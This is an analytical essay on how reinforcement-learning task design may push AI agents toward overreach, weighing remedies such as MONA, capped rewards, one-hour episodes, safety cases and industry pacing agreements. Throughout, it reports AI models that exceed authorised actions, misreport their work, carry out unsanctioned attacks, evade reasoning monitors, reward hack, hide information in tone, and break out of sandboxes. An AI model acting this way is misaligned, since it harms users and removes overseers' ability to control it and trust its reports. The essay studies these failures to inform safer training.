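His argument works best for faults that users notice and dislike. Customers may never learn about a covert action, and they may not care much about harm to strangers. They may also welcome the persistence that leads to overreach. Suppose one agent finishes 60% of its jobs and never oversteps, while another finishes 75% and oversteps once in 400 jobs. A customer with 100 jobs gets about 15 more finished by the second agent and has a 78% chance of seeing no overreach. The harm to the customer from an average overreach would have to equal the value of 60 finished jobs to cancel out that benefit.

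Some overreach could do that much damage. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. A less persistent agent would have reported that the machines were missing. Transformer quotes OpenAI describing the model as sometimes "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals". The user had asked for three deletions and the model made three, so nothing in this case suggests a limitless goal.

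### A better finisher that OpenAI held back

Developers can act on overreach that customters might tolerate. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. But it was more likely to continue without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

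*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Jain also told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is evidence that training for persistence can also lead to overreach, although OpenAI hadn't yet found the cause. OpenAI rejected a model that was better at finishing its work, which is evidence against a purely evolutionary picture.

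Although OpenAI cancelled the release, it planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later.

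A decision to release or reject a model conveys at most one bit of information, and an average of 0.47 bits if developers reject one model in ten. As with the choice of task mix, most of the effect comes from the training that follows the decision, so it matters whether that training removes the overreach or teaches the model to hide it.

### Does overreach disappear or become harder to see?

Training against unwanted behaviour can greatly reduce it, at least in tests. In an experiment described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI and Apollo Research then measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But rare,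 serious failures remained, and part of the drop may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, shows how much the setting can matter. OpenAI tried to improve its alignment through changes ranging from its text data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking in simulated hacking exercises. Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Sometimes Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless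 or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

These results fit MIRI's warning that a trait may not carry over to a new setting, but there are other explanations. AISI counted completed attacks, so Sol might have been just as willing to attack but less able to succeed. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, the results show that a score of zero on one test of scope can be a poor predictor of the score on another.

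In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work, so the version it released still had a related fault. However, the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on the shelved model.

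A grader can even reward concealment by mistake. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI found a grading tool that preferred covert refusals to open ones.

Developers might not notice whether training has removed overreach or hidden it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model oversteps 120 times in testing, 100 times openly and 20 times covertly. Graders catch 90% of the open cases and 10% of the covert ones, for a total of 92. If training removes exactly the cases they caught, 28 remain, and the same graders find about 11 of them in the next round. If training instead turns 30 of the open cases they caught into covert ones and removes the rest, 58 remain, but the graders find only about 14. Developers would see almost the same improvement either way, although the second model oversteps about twice as often.

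Developers could distinguish the two models with a test that catches covert cases, or with one that differs from anything they used in training. AISI's exercises served roughly this purpose for GPT-6 Astra. But such a test becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose a model. Picking the best of 16 candidates by their scores on AISI's exercises would convey up to four bits of information about what those exercises reward, and some of the apparent improvement might not carry over to other settings.

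## How could training tasks be limited, and at what cost?

Developers could limit the training that might produce overreach, rather than test finished models for it. The argument from the outer loop needs all five of its premises, so blocking any one of them would defeat it. Premise 1, that a model stops learning from tasks it has mastered, is mostly arithmetic, and developers can change little about it. They could block premise 2 by refusing to set harder tasks, but their models would then gain little more from reinforcement learning. They could also let tasks keep getting harder in some way and try to block premise 3, 4 or 5.

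### Many narrow services

Old heuristics fail mainly on unfamiliar tasks. A developer can therefore keep premise 3 from holding by giving each model only one narrow kind of work. Hubinger and colleagues call this task restriction and suggest building many separate AI services that together can do what a single general system would.

Drexler (2019) develops the idea at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. A service typically delivers a bounded result with bounded time and resources, so gathering power would only make it worse at its job. This also counts against premise 5. A translation service can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow task. When people need a new skill, a separate development service builds a new system, so no agent has to rewrite itself.

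The evidence for task restriction is theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, in which training divides a fixed number of bits between search and tuned habits, gives a rough idea of how much extra training it would require. With the made-up numbers used earlier (1,000 bits and 100 kinds of task), a general model gets 12.5 bits per task, 5 of them from search. Ten specialists with ten kinds of task each would get only half a bit per task from search. To reach 12.5 bits per task, they would need 1,225 bits of training in total, 22.5% more than the general model. With 1,000 kinds of task, 100 specialists would need 9,750 bits in total to match a general model trained with 1,000. In this model, the extra training needed to avoid search therefore rises steeply with the variety of tasks.

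Drexler claims that his approach sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality, partly because he expects AI to automate more and more of the development work. He acknowledges the criticism that so many separate systems could be expensive to develop. The toy model supports this criticism, but it exaggerates the cost by assuming that different kinds of task have nothing in common. In practice, the specialists could all start from the same pretrained language model. That would save a lot of money but weaken the safeguard, because the pretrained model will have learned something about planning from human text.

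Drexler warns that narrow services, when linked, might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and calls for more study of when this happens. People could also use the services to build an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making money. He considers this a particularly difficult problem.

### Reward for a promising step

A second option keeps the tasks long and varied but changes what earns reward. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested in three small environments. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives a step credit for every later reward in the episode, but MONA gives it credit only for

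r_MONA = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

A model trained this way can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as each step looks good to the overseer in advance. It gets no extra reward for a plan that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand, so under MONA part of premise 4 no longer holds. Planners may still do better on hard tasks, but training no longer favours long-range plans that the overseer could only justify by their results.

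In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered, so the first model could make its own job easier by writing correct but trivial tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 1, and the program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 95% of the trivial ones. The test score has a weight of 0.1, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step a reward of 0.70 for thorough tests and 1.05 for trivial ones. MONA gives that step 0.1 in both cases.

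MONA is designed to create a tie like the one between the planner and the heuristic. MONA training gives the model no reason to start writing trivial tests, but it wouldn't stop a model that already wrote them. In the experiment, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward, but those trained with MONA wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote simulated loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one after reading only the rewritten version. In the data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and it got nearly every decision right with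 almost no penalties. For example, when a Welsh applicant's income was barely above her expenses, the model praised her low debt, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it stressed how little money she had left. The model trained with MONA got about 70% of decisions right, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

The monitor may not have caused the secrecy. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

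The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera and push in a second box for more reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original team's released data, that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time. The agent trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. However, the MONA agent's approval scores came from a policy that already did the task properly, which is much better guidance than a developer would have for a new problem.

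These results are about cheating, not maximizing, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. But they show that changing how far back credit for a reward extends can change what a model learns, even when every individual reward stays the same.

### What MONA gives up

The main drawback is that a model can't learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer doesn't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

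On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, argued that the loss in performance may be moderate because judging an idea is easier than having it. He said he often recognises a good research proposal he wouldn't have thought of himself. A theorem in the paper supports a modest version of this claim. If the approval score equals the reward that an expert could expect to collect after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. The theorem doesn't establish how much better the agent would do. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested testing this by training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval score, then measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

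Approval is also expensive, so developers would want to train a model to predict it. Heath tried this in the camera environment. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. More training might help, since he trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the intended task would seldom manage to cheat either.

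MONA also stops working if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision after each rewrite, and the outcome became the approval score. The model soon learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Even with good approval, MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge a more serious gap in their blog post, also called *MONA*. A model whose goal differs from its reward could take a single step that commits it to pursuing that goal in later steps. MONA doesn't rule out such a step, although it doesn't reward it.

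The researchers did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because people could still notice cheating and correct it before it did serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face a year and a half later weakens that reason.

### A clear finish line

Developers could also block premise 5, that successful planners tend to be maximizers, by giving no extra reward for doing more than enough. For example, they could announce a target speed and give the same reward to every program that meets it, rather than rewarding every gain in speed. A maximizer would then have no advantage over a planner that stops at the target. If developers also subtracted a little reward for each extra step, the maximizer would be at a disadvantage.

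A pass/fail target still rewards an agent for becoming more certain of passing, as in the earlier comparison of agents that stop checking at 95% and 99%. The score can't rise above 1, but the agent can earn that score more often, and training responds to the average over many attempts. A penalty for each check gives the agent a reason to stop. In the example where the chance of failure started at 5% and halved with each check, a penalty of 0.01 stopped the agent after two checks. If customers can accept only one or two failures in 10,000, the developer has to cut the penalty to 0.0001, and the agent stops after eight checks.

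As with length penalties, GRPO scales up even such a small penalty to full size when every attempt in a group passes. But when half the attempts fail, a penalty of 0.01 changes an attempt's advantage by only about 0.02. The penalty therefore has the most effect on tasks the model has mastered, where extra effort is least useful, and barely discourages the model from trying on harder tasks.

The camera environment shows how a finish line can fail, although the researchers didn't design it to test one. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but a second box added 1 to the reward. Each step subtracted 0.01 and the episode lasted at most 50 steps, so the step penalties could total only 0.5. Capping the total reward at 1 would have removed the benefit of the second box. The finish line also depended on a camera that the agent could block. Similarly, a penalty for computing time won't discourage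 a coding agent from using servers that the developer isn't measuring.

Developers who avoided open-ended scores would lose some of their most useful training tasks, such as making another model train faster. They could instead replace the score with a series of targets, raising the target each time the agent reaches it. The agent would still improve, and if told the current target, it would have no reason to go beyond it. Developers would have to reveal the target, though, because a hidden one would again reward the agent for going as far as it can.

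It can also be hard to decide what counts as enough. Quantilization, proposed in 2015, aims for a result that is fairly good relative to some range of possible results, instead of the best one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers will struggle to choose both the range and how high in it to aim. It is obvious what counts as enough when the task is to fix a failing unit test, but for a research project nobody may know in advance.

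### Training an agent to do less

A developer could attack premise 5 more directly by penalising an agent for doing too much. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, MIRI imagines an expensive set of practice problems that would penalise an AI for trying harder than a problem requires, or for persisting when success would take too much effort. MIRI doubts that companies would build such a set, and predicts that even a huge international project would produce only "a surface patch".

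It is hard to set the right penalty for using resources outside the repository. Suppose that using them raises an agent's pass rate on hard bugs from 40% to 60%, and that each pass earns a reward of 1. To outweigh the gain, the penalty must exceed 0.4 if graders catch this half the time, and 2 if they catch it one time in ten. If harder tasks make outside resources more useful, the penalty has to rise. But a very large penalty might teach the agent to give up whenever it isn't sure what it is allowed to do.

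Training can also favour overreach that the graders miss. Farquhar and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that earns money by sending ransomware. If its developer penalises it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. They compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In their view, MONA would avoid the problem, because compressing the code wouldn't make the step look more useful to the overseer.

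MIRI expects a surface patch mainly because it thinks "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything else that pushes harder". A lazy AI might therefore become less lazy as it grew more capable, reflected on itself and changed its own workings. It would also need to be lazy about everything it wants, because an agent with even one unsatisfied preference still has a reason to act.

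A lazy AI might also find it easier to build a helper than to do the work itself, and the helper need not be lazy. For today's agents, the nearest equivalent is passing the job to another copy of the model, which may take a single command. Training tasks would therefore have to count a helper's work as the agent's own.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes the best reply to MIRI's argument, which is that many goals come with their own limit. "Fix this bug" isn't obviously more complicated than "push the world toward as much working code as possible", and an agent that learns the first goal directly has no drive to do more that would need restraining once the tests pass. MIRI's argument is stronger for an agent with many goals, or with a vague one such as curing cancer. It is also mainly a prediction about superintelligence, so training could still make weaker systems safer.

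Such a patch may explain why GPT-6 Astra's results in OpenAI's tests conflict with its results in AISI's. A patch may still be worth having, but a developer shouldn't rely on it alone.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah hope instead that the way people assemble a system will make it try "just hard enough". Safety would then depend less on the character of any one component. This partly answers MIRI's doubts about instilling laziness in a model, but it works only if the whole system keeps its limits.

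### A one-hour limit

On *AXRP*, Lindner gave a simple example of such a limit. A developer could let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He noted that training chatbots on human feedback already resembles MONA, because it usually optimizes one response at a time.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to move a company's billing records to a new database, a job that would take the agent 40 hours. The developer trains it only on one-hour episodes. A person checks the plan for each episode before it starts. Afterwards, the agent's reward depends on whether its work passes that hour's tests and whether a reviewer thinks the work will help the project. A program then saves the work and starts the next episode. No reward depends on whether the whole move succeeds.

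A one-hour limit on episodes blocks premise 2 for one kind of difficulty, since the developer can't make tasks harder by lengthening episodes beyond an hour. It also blocks premise 4 for plans that extend beyond the hour, unless a reviewer understands them. But tasks can still get harder within the hour, and training can still make the agent better at planning within that time.

The first cost is the reviewers' time. If reviewing an hour of work takes 15 minutes and an expert charges $150 an hour, reviewing all 40 hours costs $1,500. That may be acceptable for a customer's project. But GRPO compares several attempts, so reviewing eight attempts at each hour would cost $12,000, five times the $2,400 per task that Barber and Denain estimate for computing. The developer would probably train a model to do most of the reviewing, and would then face the problem Heath tried to solve.

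The agent would also miss out on some useful work whose benefits come late. A good reviewer would probably approve of spending three hours at the start on a tool that checks every converted record and saves ten hours later. But hourly reviewers might always reject an odd way of arranging the data that only proved useful in hour 35, while ordinary reinforcement learning could discover its value.

Splitting long jobs into short tasks would cause more errors at the handovers. A 40-hour job split into one-hour tasks has 39 handovers. If each has a 1% chance of losing something important, the job gets through all of them intact 68% of the time, or 82% if checks catch half of the losses. Splitting works better for building a database than for original research, where each surprise may require a new plan. People would have to keep revising the plan, and the project would depend on their ability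 to see what should come next.

Clock time is also a poor measure of how much an agent can do. Lindner recommends choosing the longest step in which the model can't cause a catastrophe or start a plan that people can't undo. As agents get faster, that step may shrink to minutes. Running many agents at once weakens a time limit too. If 1,200 agents, the number in the Hugging Face incident, each work for an hour, they do a total of 50 days of work.

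### How long-range optimization could return

Even if each training episode lasts at most an hour, the program that joins these hours into a longer project can bring back the long-term optimization the developer removed. Suppose the program chooses among several plans, decides which pieces to repeat, and writes the instructions for the next hour. If the developer adjusts it according to how many 40-hour projects succeed, the system as a whole is optimizing over 40 hours. This is an example of Drexler's worry about linked services. The developer could avoid it by fixing the program's rules in advance, or by having people judge changes to those rules without using project results, but either would make the program harder to improve.

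Training on saved examples of success could have the same effect. The developer might keep the records of successful projects and train the agent to imitate each hour of them. Wang and colleagues showed that imitating a model's own successes is equivalent to pass/fail reinforcement learning, so this training would give the first hour credit for what happened in the fortieth, even if the developer thought of it as ordinary data collection.

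Results can also regain influence through the reviewers, who will naturally look at how earlier projects turned out and try to judge better next time. Learning general lessons this way seems hard to avoid and may be fairly harmless. But if a developer trains the reviewing model to predict which projects will succeed, the model may approve steps that lead to success by means no person would accept.

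The agent could also start something that keeps running after its hour ends. On *AXRP*, Filan imagined an AI handing a task to another optimizer, perhaps a computer program or a company. An overseer might correctly expect the optimizer to meet its target without being able to predict how. Lindner agreed that approving the handoff would effectively bring the outcome back into the reward. For the billing project, the limit would have to cover the agent and every program it leaves running.

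Customers may undo the limit through their own training. Drexler points out that a developer can release a system that no longer learns, but a customer may still be able to adjust it. A retailer could take the one-hour agent and train it on monthly profit. The agent would already know how to plan within an hour, so the retailer wouldn't have to teach it planning from scratch. Mercor's work on GLM 4.7 used about $500,000 of computing power, which many large companies could afford. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to run training with longer episodes or open-ended scores. If it publishes the weights, it can't enforce the limit.

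## Would developers keep to such limits?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons, which counts against the view that competition rules out restraint. But a pause can end once new safeguards are ready, whereas a one-hour limit on episodes or a ban on open-ended scores would have to stay in force while rivals trained without such limits.

### What the pauses stopped

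After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, while smaller runs continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, though some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

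These measures restricted tool access and scale. OpenAI wanted stronger isolation, wider monitoring and better evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it described no limit on how hard or long a training task could be. It did accept a continuing increase in computing. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so the same amount of computing would allow about 17% fewer attempts.

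IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of agents tried to escape from the restricted environments and found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. That rules out tasks on live websites, but a developer can still build or buy copies of those sites and set tasks of any length and difficulty on them.

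Task length did contribute to one pause. In July, OpenAI described suspending internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks because it had failed in ways that existing tests missed. The company wrote new tests, began monitoring whole runs and then restored limited access. OpenAI was restricting the use of a finished model rather than the tasks used to train it.

Anthropic came closer to restricting the tasks themselves. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring the company was producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. Presumably nobody could replace mastered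 tasks with harder ones in production during that month, so the freeze in effect stopped part of the outer loop, although Anthropic imposed it to repair the tasks rather than to keep them easy.

That summer, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed systems in which models work. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some environments were still on hold until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic had a better detector of escape attempts. Anthropic chose which environments to pause by risk, so an easy hacking exercise could be on hold while a very hard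 mathematics problem stayed in use.

In November, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, until at least January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before any new frontier model can help build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Since models now help write training tasks, the wait might slightly slow the supply of harder ones.

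In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes pacing as laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The 2026 pauses fit that description. They are good evidence that developers will accept a delay of weeks, but much weaker evidence that developers would permanently give up a kind of training that works.

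### Tasks with no honest solution

Developers have a practical reason to check how hard their tasks are, even if they don't want to limit difficulty. Anthropic found that environments where models can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. The arithmetic of GRPO may explain why. Suppose a task has no honest solution, but the model passes by cheating on 2% of attempts. About 15% of groups of eight attempts then contain both passes and failures, and the update favours cheating in each of them.

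Making a task set harder can raise the share of tasks that are broken. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are sound and already mastered by the model, 150 are sound but still hard, and 50 are broken, with no honest solution. The broken tasks make up 5% of the full set, but 25% of what remains once the developer drops the mastered ones. A filter that removes tasks with a pass rate of zero won't catch the broken tasks that the model has learned to cheat on.

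Anthropic tested the effect of bad environments by training a model on 80 real ones that models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the original model nor the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved as much. The experiment didn't compare easy and hard tasks, so it supports a limit on faulty tasks better than a limit on difficulty. A developer could accept Anthropic's conclusion and still make its training tasks much longer, provided each could be solved without cheating and had a sound grader.

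### Could a safety case cover the choice of tasks?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

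*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The documentation covers training for good behaviour, containment and monitoring. Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run.

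By November, OpenAI had put safety cases into practice, and it acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. This is a real change from treating safety mainly as a question to settle before release. However, OpenAI writes the case, employs the reviewers and is harmed by any delay. The dissent report will help only if its writer can stop a valuable run without damaging their career.

The guidelines already cover training tasks to some extent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI suggests having both agents and people check training datasets, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their environment. These measures address faults in individual tasks, so they wouldn't necessarily stop a developer from replacing a thousand sound one-hour tasks with a thousand sound 40-hour tasks, or from adding well-built environments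 whose scores have no upper limit.

A safety case could cover that choice if its writers made specific claims about the task set, such as that no episode lasts more than an hour, that every reward has a maximum the agent can reach, and that no reward depends on a later episode. They would support these claims with the full list of environments, a record of episode lengths, the graders' code and the results of overreach tests on saved copies of the model. To exceed any of these limits, the developer would have to write a new case and give reviewers another chance to veto the run.

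The case would also have to cover tasks that don't exist when training begins. Reviewers can't inspect the later problems from a generator like the one Zeng and colleagues built, so they would have to approve the rule that produces them and set a level at which training stops for another review. They might also require that developers be able to undo recent training. Anthropic did this informally in February, when it noticed signs of reward hacking in its Mythos Preview model, discarded three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

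### If a rival doesn't stop

A pessimistic argument about competition starts from the claim that training on long, varied tasks makes an AI better at pursuing outcomes, and therefore more useful for AI research. A strongly outcome-driven AI might then appear in three ways. The leading company might train on long tasks to speed up its research. If it refuses, a rival might train on them, improve its models faster and take the lead. Or the leader might stay ahead without such training and use its models to advise governments on how to stop everyone else from building such an AI. That advice might be poor, because the models weren't trained on long-range problems. A government could compensate with authoritarian force or settle for weak restrictions, under which a third party eventually builds the AI anyway.

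A leader's room to keep such limits depends on the size of its lead and how much long tasks speed up a rival. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its limits slow its progress by 20%, while the rival keeps the normal pace. The rival gains a fifth of a month every month and catches up in 30 months. If long tasks also double the rival's pace, it catches up in five months. UNN reports that a METR study found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, so a doubling isn't absurd. But METR's figure covers all of that help, and long training tasks probably account for only part of it.

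A leading developer can therefore give up some of its lead to be cautious, and might use less driven systems to learn how to align more driven ones. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* urged Anthropic to hold back its next top models until about the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. According to UNN, Anthropic has since suspended the public release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. A company can still learn from a finished model it holds back, so it gives up less than it would by refusing to train on certain tasks.

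Developers may not keep to such limits in a close race. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's April 2025 framework already had a provision for responding to a rival that releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended. UNN attributes the shorter wait to the need to balance safety against investors' demands for quick releases.

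Customers might pay for restraint when it makes a product better. thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as normal business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. But customers see only the finished model, so competition for them rewards a developer for controlling visible overreach, not for limiting training tasks.

### What have the companies agreed to?

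Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means the company puts safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, from pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which calls for more such coordination. Anthropic says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

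In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman promised to do the same. According to UNN, Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

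Later that September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). thezvi also describes plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

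None of these plans, as the companies and news reports describe them, limits how long training tasks can be or how developers score them. Still, an evaluator inside a company could in principle inspect its tasks, and a standards body could set limits for all its members. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's argument that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Without shared definitions, one company might count a task as an hour long while another counts the same task as a full day of work.

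OpenAI went further on 30 November by proposing shared limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common rules would let a company be cautious without losing ground to its rivals.

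To measure progress toward these thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictions bring the number down.

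Perplexity is a poor measure of what harder training tasks do, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing long jobs without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An agreement that relied heavily on perplexity might encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where they could make models more capable without approaching the limit, unless the other evaluations prevented this.

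### What would an outside evaluator have to see?

An agreement to limit training tasks would need inspections, because each company could gain by breaking it. Suppose secret training on forbidden tasks would gain a company three months of progress, and the penalty would set it back six. If the company keeps the gain even when caught, the agreement deters cheating only if inspectors have more than a 50% chance of catching it.

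An evaluator would need a complete list of the training environments, the number of attempts at each one, and the pass rates at several points in the run. Pass rates show how quickly the model masters its tasks and when developers replace them. But pass rates depend on the model as well as the task, and some passes can come from cheating, so the evaluator would also have to read some of the attempts.

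The time a task takes a human is a more stable measure but expensive to check. Paying one expert $150 an hour to complete a 40-hour task would cost $6,000, so timing 300 such tasks would cost $1.8 million. The company would also have to show those experts material it might prefer to keep secret. The clock time of an agent's episode is easy to record but can't replace human time, because agents are getting faster.

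The evaluator would also need the graders' code, because deleting the line that caps a reward at 1 can make a bounded task open-ended without changing the instructions or files. When a developer splits a job into one-hour episodes, as in the billing project, the evaluator would also have to check whether an hour's reward depends on later hours. This would require looking at how reviewers assign approval, whether the developer trains on records of successful projects, and how the developer adjusts the program that joins the episodes.

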